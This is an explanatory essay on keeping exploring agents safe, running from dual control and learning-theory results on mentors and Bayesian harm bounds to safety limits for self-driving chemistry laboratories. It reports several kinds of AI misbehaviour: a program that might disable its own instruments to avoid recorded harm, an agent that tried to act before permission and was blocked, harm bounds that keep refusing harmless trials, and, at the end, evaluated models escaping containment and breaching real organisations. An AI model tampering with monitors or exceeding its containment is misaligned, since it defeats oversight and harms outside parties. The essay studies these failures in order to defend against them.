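$$\mathbb{E}\big[(10 - bu)^2\big] = 100 - 20\,\hat b\,u + (\hat b^2 + \sigma^2)\,u^2, \qquad u = \frac{10\,\hat b}{\hat b^2 + \sigma^2}$$

The table compares the two rules, using the earlier formula for information and a thermometer with an error of 1 K.

| Spread per gram | Naive amount | Information about the salt (bits) | Cautious amount | Information about the salt (bits) |
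|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 K | 10 g | 3.3 | 5 g | 2.4 |
| 3 K | 10 g | 4.9 | 1 g | 1.7 |
| 10 K | 10 g | 6.6 | 0.10 g | 0.5 |
| 30 K | 10 g | 8.2 | 0.01 g | 0.1 |

Under the cautious rule, the chemist learns least when she is most uncertain about the salt's effect. If she thought warming and cooling equally likely, so that $\hat b$ was zero, she would add no salt and never find out what it does. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) calls this the "turn-off phenomenon".

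The best controller would look several steps ahead and count the future value of what each action reveals. In principle an engineer can calculate this by working backwards from the last step, but the calculation is usually too large. *Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) solves the problem exactly for a class of linear systems with a single input, assuming that an opponent chooses the unknown response and the disturbances. The resulting controller adds random variation to its actions until it has enough data, then follows the naive rule.

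Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse showed that probing is useless when the uncertainty left after each measurement doesn't depend on what the controller did. If the chemist knew exactly what the salt does and was unsure only of the mixture's starting temperature, she would learn the same from the thermometer however much salt she added. She could then estimate the temperature and choose the amount of salt as two separate tasks. But she can't learn the effect of an unknown salt without adding some.

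All these calculations apply only when better actions can later make up for a bad one, so they don't help if the salt might burst the vessel.

### An agent that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examine what happens to an agent that always explores enough to find the best course of action. At each step the agent acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. They call the agent *strongly asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward approaches the best possible in every environment a computer could simulate.

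This demand is weaker than it looks, because "the best possible" means the best from the agent's current position. An agent in an inescapable trap still meets it, since no agent could do better from there.

The theorem needs one assumption, called No Heaven: in the true environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with even a small fixed probability.

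If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world anyone with ordinary freedom of action has some means of self-destruction. They point out that mental hospitals have to treat even a pen as a possible means.

The proof first shows that the agent must never stop trying any action. Suppose it has taken some action 50 times in a certain kind of situation, with poor results, and never takes it again. Its experience can't rule out an environment that behaves exactly like the true one for the first 50 tries and gives maximal reward forever after the 51st. Since the agent is supposed to do well in every possible environment, it has to make the 51st try. The same argument applies to the 52nd try and every one after that.

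If each try carries at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destruction, the probability of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, this bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 tries and 0.005 per cent after 10,000. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to try, which means it is incapacitated.

Exploring less and less often does not help. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ never stops exploring for good, because the sum of those probabilities grows without bound. The theorem also covers some agents that choose experiments for their information. One is Inq, which the same three researchers designed in an earlier paper, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). Inq is more likely to explore the more information it expects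 to gain, and the theorem applies to it because the 2019 paper proves that it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

The theorem doesn't specify when the destruction happens, and it might come long after any real machine has stopped working. The proof also applies only if the agent must do well in every computable environment, including those in which the 51st try leads to paradise. It no longer applies if a designer can justify ruling such environments out. SafeOpt rules them out by limiting the slope, so a poor reading at one setting means the next can't give a wonderful result.

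### What giving up the guarantee buys

An agent that only maximises expected reward according to its beliefs may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown step, after which it always pays 1. The agent initially believes there is an even chance that the second action will never pay.

At the start, trying the second action is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability it assigns to the action never giving a reward rises to 102 in 103. Each step in the example counts for a tenth of the value of the whole future, so by trying again the agent would almost certainly lose a tenth of the reward it could otherwise expect, for about a 1 per cent chance of doubling that reward. It therefore never tries again. If the second action begins to give rewards at step 150,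 the agent never finds out and gets half the possible reward forever.

An agent must accept a loss like this to be able to stop exploring. Accepting it doesn't make the agent safe, since the agent may still do something deadly before it stops if its beliefs make the risk look worthwhile.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward, but it sometimes hands control to the mentor, more often when it expects to learn more by watching. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of handing over control falls to zero. The probability falls to zero because Mentee's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is finite, which limits how much it can learn.

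They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq and two other agents built to explore everything, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee also earned more than its mentor, although it handed over control in only about 7 per cent of steps. It learned from the mentor which squares were safe and worked out for itself how to use them.

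The proof covers only Mentee's exploration, which is as safe as the mentor. When Mentee acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and destroy itself.

### How often an agent has to ask

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for a guarantee that covers every action. Their agent meets a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of the probabilities for the actions taken. The *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's.

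Their first result is that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a smaller and smaller share of steps as $T$ grows, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even if the mentor never does.

The proof uses a world divided into sections, where knowing which action is safe in one section reveals nothing about the others. For example, situations could be numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks which action is safe 1,000 times in a million steps learns about at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest it has to guess, and it is wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 dangerous choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 80,000.

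The agent in this example fails, even though no single choice is reckless, because its small risks add up and because it cannot use one section to learn about another, as in Young's example of the hidden coin.

The positive result therefore needs two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy is *learnable*, which means that it belongs to a known family of policies simple enough for a program to learn to predict when mistakes do no harm. The second is *local generalisation*. Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action $y$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi(x)$ be the mentor's action there. Then for some constant $L$ and any two situations,

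$$\big|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

If situations $x$ and $x'$ are similar, the mentor's advice for $x'$ is nearly as safe to follow in $x$ as his advice for $x$ would be. This is another regularity assumption, applied to advice instead of readings.

With both assumptions, a fairly simple agent works. It learns to predict the mentor's action from his earlier answers. It acts on a prediction only if he has recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks him. It also asks at random now and then. Learning keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. As $T$ grows, both the regret and the share of steps in which the agent asks go to zero.

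The share of steps on which the agent asks a question may go to zero very slowly. Ignoring logarithms, the guaranteed upper bound on that share is proportional to $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of quantities that describe a situation. To halve the bound, the agent needs to run 64 times as long with one quantity and about 4 trillion times as long with ten. These figures are for the worst case, and a real agent might do much better, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a supervisor could stop watching a complicated process.

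An agent can also avoid catastrophe by accomplishing nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where an action can permanently rule out later options and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so reward lost by falling into a trap counts against the agent even if it acts well afterwards. Under similar assumptions, the average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both go to zero over time. The bound on questions also improves. With ten quantities, halving the share takes about 4 million times as long, instead of 4 trillion.

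Their defence of local generalisation shows how much the assumption depends on the designer's description of situations. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that listed only size, and the designer would need one that represented the two spots as very different. The agent doesn't need that description, but it must be able to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. For a new chemical reaction, that could mean recognising that 61 K is unlike 60 K because a second reaction has started.

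### What a mentor is worth when nobody knows the answer

Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call Heaven or Hell to illustrate why an agent needs outside help. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell them apart beforehand, so on its own it can only guess, but a mentor who knows which is which can help it choose correctly the first time.

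In research, though, the mentor may have to guess too. The guarantees all compare the agent with the mentor, so an agent that matches a mentor who is guessing is no safer than that mentor. The doctors at Northwick Park were qualified to supervise a drug trial, but an agent that had learned from them would have given the same dose of TGN1412. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that if there is no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use the agent at all.

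But a mentor can be useful without knowing the answer to the target question. The metallurgist couldn't tell an agent the conductivity of her new alloy, but she could tell it that a few milliamps are harmless. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that makes this precise for a simpler setting with finitely many states and hypotheses. If the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent can eventually do as well as possible, even though the mentor doesn't. A mentor is therefore most useful when people know what is safe but not what will happen, and least useful for a question like the chemist's at the anvil, where knowing what is safe would mean knowing the answer.

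Instead of letting the mentor choose the action, the agent could propose actions and let him veto the dangerous ones, which would interfere less with its work. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if he can recognise danger. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor will often avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it would never occur to him, and he might not recognise it as dangerous if an agent proposed it. In that case it is safer to let him choose the action.

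An agent that can't ask for help may still be able to abstain. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that sees a situation and either abstains, for a payoff of zero, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing has a payoff of at most 1, but there is no limit on how much the agent can lose. The agent knows that the policy does well in familiar situations and that the policy's payoff changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. When it abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had committed.

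If every situation is far from familiar, no strategy works. Suppose the agent faces 100 such situations, and there is an even chance that committing gains 1 every time or loses 99 every time. If the agent never commits, it misses out on a total gain of 100 half the time. If it commits once to find out, it loses 99 half the time. Either way, it does about 50 worse on average than an agent that knew the answer. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such cases the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of situations.

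When some situations are closer to familiar ones, the agent can learn. It commits within a trusted region, except where its results already show that committing is harmful, and its average loss per step then goes to zero. But "not yet shown to be harmful" is the permissive standard of the EffTox trials, and the size of the trusted region depends on how large a loss the designer will accept. For an agent in a chemistry laboratory, the designer would have to set that limit below the loss from a burst vessel.

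### The worst prediction among credible theories

A mentor or a trusted region determines where the agent may act. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead ask how much harm an action might do according to any theory that the evidence still supports. They assume that one of the theories is true, but nobody knows which. Averaging the theories' predictions is risky because the true theory may be in the minority. The highest prediction of harm can't be lower than the true theory's, but when there are many theories, at least one will predict harm from almost any action.

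Their compromise is to consider only theories that are credible enough. They rank the theories from highest to lowest *posterior*, the probability each has given the data so far, and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. The harm bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

Suppose a program is considering an experiment and has three theories about it.

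| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Posterior divided by running total | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the program keeps A and B, and the bound is 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, it keeps all three, and the bound is 0.9. The posterior-weighted average prediction is 0.014. If the builder forbids any experiment with more than a 10 per cent chance of harm, the program will run this experiment under the first setting and refuse it under the second.

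The choice of $\alpha$ isn't a matter of taste if the builder wants a guarantee. Let $\delta$ be the probability of failure that she will accept. The bound holds at every step, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior probability of the true theory})$$

The reason is that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true theory's posterior to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could make money on average by waiting to sell until it did. So the true theory's posterior has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. If the threshold is lower than that, the true theory will almost always stay on the committee.

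This condition is hard to meet. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the builder would have to give the true theory a prior above one half. If its prior is 0.01 and she accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. If the true theory isn't on her list, its prior is zero and no value of $\alpha$ meets the condition. The bound therefore could not have protected T2 Laboratories, which did not know about the second reaction. The builder still has to estimate the chance that all her theories are wrong.

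### Theories that disagree about the result but agree that it is harmless

Bengio and colleagues use the credible theories to block dangerous actions. The same theories also show whether a program can learn safely. An experiment is informative if the theories predict different results, and it has a low harm bound if they all predict that harm is unlikely, so an experiment can meet both conditions.

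Suppose theories A, B and C predict that the chemist's reaction will heat the mixture by 40, 60 and 90 K, and that the vessel bursts if the temperature rises by 80 K. A run at full strength would show which theory is right, but it would burst the vessel if C is right. If she dilutes the mixture to a third of its strength and the rise shrinks in proportion, the predictions become 13, 20 and 30 K. She can still tell them apart almost perfectly with a thermometer that has an error of 1 K. With the posteriors in the table above, both runs yield about 0.5 bits of information, but no theory predicts that the diluted run will burst the vessel.

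Now suppose that the theories differ only about whether a second reaction starts above 60 K. They all predict the same reading for any run that stays below 60 K, so the chemist learns nothing about the second reaction from such runs, however many she makes. To settle the question, she would need either a run that might burst the vessel or a surrogate, such as heating a few grams. To tell whether the two uncertainties can be separated, she can ask whether the credible theories predict different results for any run that they all predict to be harmless.

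If what makes an experiment informative can't be separated from what makes it dangerous, a strict harm bound can bring back the turn-off phenomenon. Even if theory C is false, the program refuses the trial that would refute it as long as C is credible. No other trial bears on the question, so C stays credible and the program keeps refusing. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may predict harm from a harmless action no matter how much data the program collects. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

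They also describe two theories that ordinary data cannot separate, because both make the same predictions while the instruments work. In one theory, the variable the program tracks means that harm has occurred, and in the other it means that the instruments have recorded harm. A program that used only the second theory could avoid recorded harm by disabling the instruments. If both theories stay in the credible set, and tampering is itself harmful under the first theory, the harm bound gives the program a reason to avoid even a first attempt at tampering.

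### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their bound on a problem in which the size of a reward determines both success and harm. The problem was a *bandit*, a standard test for learning programs, named after slot machines, in which a program repeatedly chooses among arms that give different rewards. Theirs had 10 arms and exploded, ending the game, if a single reward exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold at the average reward of the best arm in a typical game, so the arm with the highest average reward was also the one most likely to cause an explosion.

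Each arm had a known list of 10 features, and a hidden string of 10 binary digits determined which features added to the payment. This gave 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. Payments varied randomly around each arm's average, and every payment gave evidence about all the arms. A game lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each safety rule. Before each step, the rule removed every arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a limit, and the game ended if no arm remained.

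With $\alpha$ close to 1, the program relied only on the theory it rated most probable, so it seldom rejected an arm and often blew up. With $\alpha$ close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so it rarely blew up but earned little. Between these extremes, the bound did about as well as the simpler method of averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. One would expect this when the danger comes from the reward itself, since a rule that removes the danger must also remove most of the reward.

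The values of $\alpha$ that worked reasonably well came with no useful guarantee. With 1,024 equally likely theories, guaranteeing at most a 5 per cent chance of failure requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, well within the range where the program does almost nothing. In a separate test without safety rules, the bound overestimated the true danger far more often than the theorem guarantees. But with a large $\alpha$ it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had an even chance of exploding. Its good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, where the bound mattered less.

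One version of the rule had an unfair advantage because it used the true theory. With a strict limit, it almost never let the agent explode, but with a limit of 10 per cent per step it often did. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93 per cent chance of exploding. Even when the danger is known perfectly, the limit has to depend on how many times the agent will act, especially in a program that searches at the edge of its safe set.

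### Honest predictions and missing data

A program also has to compute these probabilities, and for any large set of theories it can only approximate them. A neural network trained to do this might understate harm. To address this risk, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor only to explain a fixed body of data, and never rewarding it for what happens after someone uses its predictions. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that predictors that do this are rare among all possible ones and that nothing in the training favours them. They prove, under assumptions about the training, that the training is unlikely to produce one.

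A guardrail then compares the predicted harm from an action with the predicted harm from abstaining, and withholds the action if it raises the odds of harm too much. Comparing the two accounts for the possibility that doing nothing is also dangerous. If the odds of harm are 1 in 68 with an experiment and 1 in 999 without it, the experiment multiplies the odds by about 15. If the odds without it are already 1 in 99, the experiment multiplies them by only about 1.5, and a guardrail might reasonably allow it.

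The proof limits harm as judged by the best predictions anyone could make from the available data, and those predictions may be wrong. It doesn't cover mistakes that come from having too little data, which are an experimenter's main concern.

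## Set limits for a discovery agent in practice

In a self-driving laboratory, software uses each result to choose the next experiment, and automated equipment carries it out. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, such a laboratory works "within a defined experimental domain". Someone has to define that domain. It can't be derived from the theorems about learning agents, because they depend on a mentor, a list of theories or a similarity assumption that a person supplies.

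How much the limits matter depends on what the agent does unsupervised. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades chemical agents built on large language models by the widest feedback loop they close without a person. At the lowest level, a person or a fixed procedure makes every important decision. The agent revises its own calculations at the second level, acts on the results of physical experiments at the third, and sets the research agenda at the fourth. A bad choice at the second level wastes computing time, but at the third it can burst a reaction vessel.

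### Who lists the hazards

A language model may overlook a hazard in plain view, even though it can draft a hazard list in seconds and its training text covers far more chemicals than any one chemist knows. In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) gave 33 models images from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. In 164 tasks, the models had to name the unsafe conditions, explain what could go wrong and plan what to do. People trained in the field took the same test.

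| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 92% | 76% | 77% |
| Overall safety score (out of 100) | 87 | 54 | 53 |
| Share of the marked unsafe conditions found | 85% | 70% | 68% |
| Serious hazards rated too low | 5.5% | 33% | 23% |

GPT-5.2 had the best overall safety score of any model in the main results, yet it underrated a third of the serious hazards. Models often overlooked transparent glassware. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered 73 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but their safety scores were 42 and 51. A good mark on a written test is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice a hazard in the laboratory.

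GPT-5.2 helped write the tasks and GPT-4o graded some of the answers, which may have affected the scores. Newer models may also do better. Still, the results agree with those from LabSafety Bench, an earlier set of about 3,000 questions. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety design for self-driving laboratories, reports significant failures on that test. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on LabSafety Bench, warns that letting a model consult reference documents does not ensure safety.

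A person and a model may still do better together. In the table, people missed about 15 per cent of the unsafe conditions and GPT-5.2 missed about 30 per cent. If their mistakes were independent, only 4.5 per cent would escape both. If the model missed everything that people missed, adding it would not help. The chemist should therefore write her list before she sees the model's, so that she doesn't repeat its omissions. The agent may add entries, but only a person should be able to remove them.

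A missing entry usually shows up first as a small event that nothing on the list explains, such as an odd smell, a leak or a brief loss of cooling. Each near-miss at T2 Laboratories was a chance to look for what the company had left out.

### Whether to separate hazard prediction from the choice of experiment

Suppose one program chooses experiments and estimates their danger, and its builder rewards it for discoveries. Whenever it understates a danger and nothing goes wrong, it gets to run a more informative experiment, so training favours low estimates even if nobody intended that.

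*Safe-SDL* proposes that an AI system plan the experiment and a separate layer of software decide whether the equipment may carry it out. That layer records the state of the equipment, reserves it, simulates the planned operation, and tests the result against limits that people have written as inequalities. If the result is within those limits, the equipment acts, and the software then checks that the operation ended as planned. A failure at any stage cancels the operation. This is meant to catch commands that are correct as code but physically dangerous.

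The design also corrects commands while an experiment is running, with a *control barrier function*. Let $h$ be the margin that remains at some moment, such as the number of kelvins between the mixture's temperature and its limit. The controller requires

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

so the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. Suppose the margin is 20 K and $\gamma$ is 0.1 per minute. The mixture may then warm by at most 2 K a minute. If each ml a minute of feed warms it by 0.4 K a minute, and cooling removes 1 K a minute, the feed rate $u$ must satisfy $0.4u - 1 \le 2$, so it can be at most 7.5 ml a minute. If the agent asks for 10, the controller delivers 7.5. If it asks for 6, the controller delivers 6. When only 5 K remain, the maximum falls to 3.75 ml a minute.

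This guarantee holds only if some available command can always slow the warming enough. A second reaction may produce so much heat that the mixture keeps warming even with the feed off and the cooling at full power. The limit must therefore be well below the temperature at which such a reaction starts, and the controller cannot discover that temperature by itself.

Other designs have begun to adopt the idea. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system that draws on Safe-SDL and checks container volumes, stirring speeds and chemical compatibility in a simulated copy of the laboratory before anything moves in the real one. Such a simulation can reject reagent combinations that someone has listed as dangerous, but it would have allowed T2's recipe.

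Even a separate and unbiased predictor misses some dangerous experiments, and the agent can choose those more often than random selection would. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 possible experiments, 100 of which are dangerous, and the predictor rejects 98 of the dangerous ones and approves everything else. An experiment picked at random from the 902 approved has about a 0.2 per cent chance of being dangerous. But the agent picks the most informative experiments, which tend to lie near the edge of what is safe, so the two dangerous ones may be among the first it runs.

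The builder can check for this by having the laboratory occasionally run an approved experiment picked at random. If readings exceed the predicted values more often in the experiments the agent chose than in the random ones, the agent is finding the predictor's mistakes.

### What a person approves before the campaign

If a person has to approve every step, the laboratory can work no faster than that person. The person can instead approve a whole series of experiments, called a campaign, within fixed limits. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tried this in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) with an agent that controlled a liquid chromatograph and mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass.

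The goal was to find which of six oxidising systems produced the largest amount of an orange-type dye compound from a simple starting material. The agent proposed which oxidants to test and in what amounts, chemists reviewed the plan, and people prepared 28 small samples by hand. The agent then drafted limits on the objective, the measuring method, the amount injected, the number of injections and the samples it could use. A researcher approved these limits and separately switched on the agent's permission to act. The agent then chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and decided which to repeat. At one point it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

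The agent made 465 calls to its software tools, and automatic checks rejected or deferred 12 of them. One was an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had given permission. Most of the others were duplicates or requests for a busy instrument. The agent never used an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit. The agent and an independent analysis ranked the same oxidant first.

This shows that software can hold an agent to limits on a real instrument. It provides little evidence about chemical danger, because chemists had reviewed the agent's choice of reactions, and the reactions were over before it began to act on its own. Each injection used a fraction of a microlitre, and a poor choice mostly wasted instrument time. Liu and colleagues state that their checks control which actions reach the instrument and do not assess whether a proposed experiment is hazardous. They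 also leave open whether the safeguards would work if the agent's decisions started new reactions.

The number of experiments needs as much thought as the range of settings. When Liu and colleagues replayed the recorded data with smaller budgets, the agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection. In the one replay where it could measure all 28 samples, it measured them in order and reached the best one at the 21st. A large budget can therefore lead to many trials that the main question doesn't need, and in a hazardous campaign each of them adds danger.

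The record of refused requests shows whether the limits are suitable. If many requests exceed the same limit, better results probably lie beyond it, and someone will soon want to raise it. If a limit has never blocked a request, nobody knows whether it works, so the builder should test it with a forbidden request before the campaign starts.

### When the agent must stop or ask

A rule that only lets the agent continue or call for help will either miss hazards or call too often. *PREVENT* (Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a mobile laboratory robot a third option, which is to stop and run a second check. While the robot drives, a camera and a gas sensor monitor for anything unusual. If either detects something, the robot stops and runs a slower image-recognition program to try to identify it. The robot resumes if the program classes the object as safe, and otherwise sends a picture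 to a chemist and waits.

They tested it on three tasks, each with 10 normal runs and 10 runs with a staged hazard, such as spilled liquid, broken glass or badly placed vials. The robot missed no hazards and raised no false alarms in the 60 runs. Without the checks, it failed in every run with a hazard. The checks lengthened normal runs by 8, 15 and 57 per cent in the three tasks.

By the rule for clean records, the miss rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent after 30 hazards without a miss. The researchers had also trained the image programs on the same kinds of hazards. The sensors were less reliable on their own. Like the language models, the cameras sometimes missed small transparent objects, and readings from open isopropanol often stayed below the gas alarm's threshold. Veeramani and colleagues describe their method as centred on tasks instead of hazards, and it would need more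 training before a robot could use it for a different job.

False alarms matter because people get used to them. Suppose one step in 1,000 is hazardous and the sensors raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of the rest. About 10 of every 11 alarms will then be false. A chemist who has pressed "continue" ten times may press it the eleventh time without looking. Response times reveal this failure, because people who dismiss alarms within a second or two are no longer checking the steps.

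Someone also has to decide what the equipment should do when it receives a stop command. A robot can usually stand still without harm, but a reaction keeps going, and if the command also switches off the stirrer or the cooling, it may cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The safe state for a reaction might be with the heating and feed off and the stirring and cooling on. Someone should rehearse reaching that state with a harmless liquid. Liu and colleagues built an emergency stop into their system but never used it during the physical campaign.

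### What the agent may never extend by itself

An agent that explores has to enlarge its safe set to make progress. It can be allowed to do so within an outer boundary that only a person can change. This boundary should cover the hazard list, the safety thresholds, the number of trials, the quantities and types of material, the equipment the agent can access, and its permission to resume after a stop.

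The rule is this strict because the agent would be relying on its model to extend its limits, and those limits are there to guard against the model's errors. If the model underestimates a danger, it will also underestimate the danger of raising the limit.

People can weaken the boundary too. About 20 minutes after approving the dye campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. This did no harm, and the agent had not changed its own limits, but it showed that a limit in the record could differ from the one a person had formally approved. A builder should include a way to amend limits with approval, because people will otherwise change them without it. The software should also compare the limits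 in force with the signed version before each experiment and stop if they differ.

### A worked case: a new range of temperatures

A chemist runs a reaction at 60 °C and full strength in a sealed 100 ml vessel that bursts at 40 bar. She wants an agent to find out whether the yield improves at temperatures up to 100 °C, where nobody has tried it.

She starts by listing the hazards. The vessel could burst, hot solvent could leak and catch fire, a second reaction could start, or toxic gas could escape when someone opens the vessel. Using a language model, she finds another hazard, that solid by-products could block the pressure relief line. She puts the vessel behind a blast shield in a ventilated enclosure, so that a burst would destroy equipment but almost certainly injure no one.

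The pressure has its own gauge, so the agent can monitor it. No run at a moderate temperature would reveal the second reaction, however, so before the campaign she heats a few grams in a calorimeter. She finds that a second reaction starts at 150 °C, and that at full strength the intended reaction would warm the mixture by 60 K if the cooling failed. To keep 20 K in reserve, the starting temperature plus this rise must not exceed 130 °C. If $T$ is the starting temperature in °C and $c$ is the strength as a fraction of full strength, and the rise is proportional to the strength, the outer boundary is

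$$T + 60c \le 130$$

The agent can go only to 70 °C without dilution, but to 100 °C at half strength. Dilution lets it cover most of the range she wanted to explore, but it also weakens the signal.

She approves 20 runs with the same reagents and vessel, temperature steps of at most 10 K, and a pressure limit of 35 bar. She will accept a 1 per cent chance of a burst over the whole campaign, so a separate hazard program rejects any run whose estimated chance of a burst is above 1 in 2,000. That program is not scored on discoveries.

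Her gauge is accurate to within 1 bar, and she believes that the pressure at half strength can't rise by more than 1 bar per kelvin. A 10 K step could therefore take the pressure to at most 11 bar above the last reading. She does the first run at half strength herself, and then the agent continues.

| Run | Temperature | Predicted peak pressure (99% range) | Reading | Highest possible pressure after another 10 K |
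|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 °C | No prediction yet | 15 bar | 26 bar |
| 2 | 70 °C | 16–23 bar | 19 bar | 30 bar |
| 3 | 80 °C | 21–27 bar | 24 bar | 35 bar |
| 4 | 90 °C | 27–33 bar | 34 bar | 45 bar |

The agent stopped after the fourth run because the reading was outside the predicted range, even though the run stayed below the ceiling and the vessel held with 6 bar to spare. The ceiling alone would have prevented hotter runs at this strength, but it would have let the agent continue at other strengths with a model whose prediction had just been wrong.

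The chemist holds a few grams at 90 °C and finds that the product slowly decomposes and gives off gas. Gas accumulates for as long as the mixture is hot, so heating time needs a limit as well as temperature. She adds the decomposition to the hazard list, sets a maximum time for each run, and signs a new approval before the agent resumes.

Her full stopping rule is short enough to pin to the enclosure. The agent turns off the heating, leaves the stirring and cooling on, and waits for a person if

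- the pressure reaches 35 bar,
- a reading falls outside its 99 per cent range, whether it is too high or too low,
- a sensor fails or two sensors disagree, or
- something happens that is not on the hazard list.

The campaign ends after 20 runs, or earlier if no permitted run is expected to reveal more than 0.1 bits about the yield. If it ends early for this reason, the agent must report the most informative run that the limits ruled out. The chemist can then decide whether the answer is worth another test on a few grams. Without this report, the strict limits could stop the agent from learning more without anyone noticing.

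### Testing dangerous capabilities in AI systems

AI developers also run experiments on their own models to test, for example, whether a model can break into computer systems. In these experiments, the unknown they are measuring is itself the danger. They can still define the target question as "the model breaks into a system" and the hazard event as "the model breaks into a real organisation's system". Containment lets the first happen without the second, because the model attacks practice targets inside a closed network, much as the chemist at the anvil strikes a few milligrams behind a shield.

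A blast shield is equally strong whether or not the compound turns out to be explosive. A closed network, however, is itself a computer system, and a model that is good at breaking into such systems may be able to get out of one. The containment is therefore most likely to fail when the model has the ability being tested. A clean record with weaker models is little reassurance, because those models never tested the containment.

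In July 2026, containment failed during an OpenAI evaluation, and the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The evaluation was safe only as long as the agents could not reach anything outside it.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. Here too, the safety argument was that the models could reach only what the test was meant to include, and that claim had been wrong for months.

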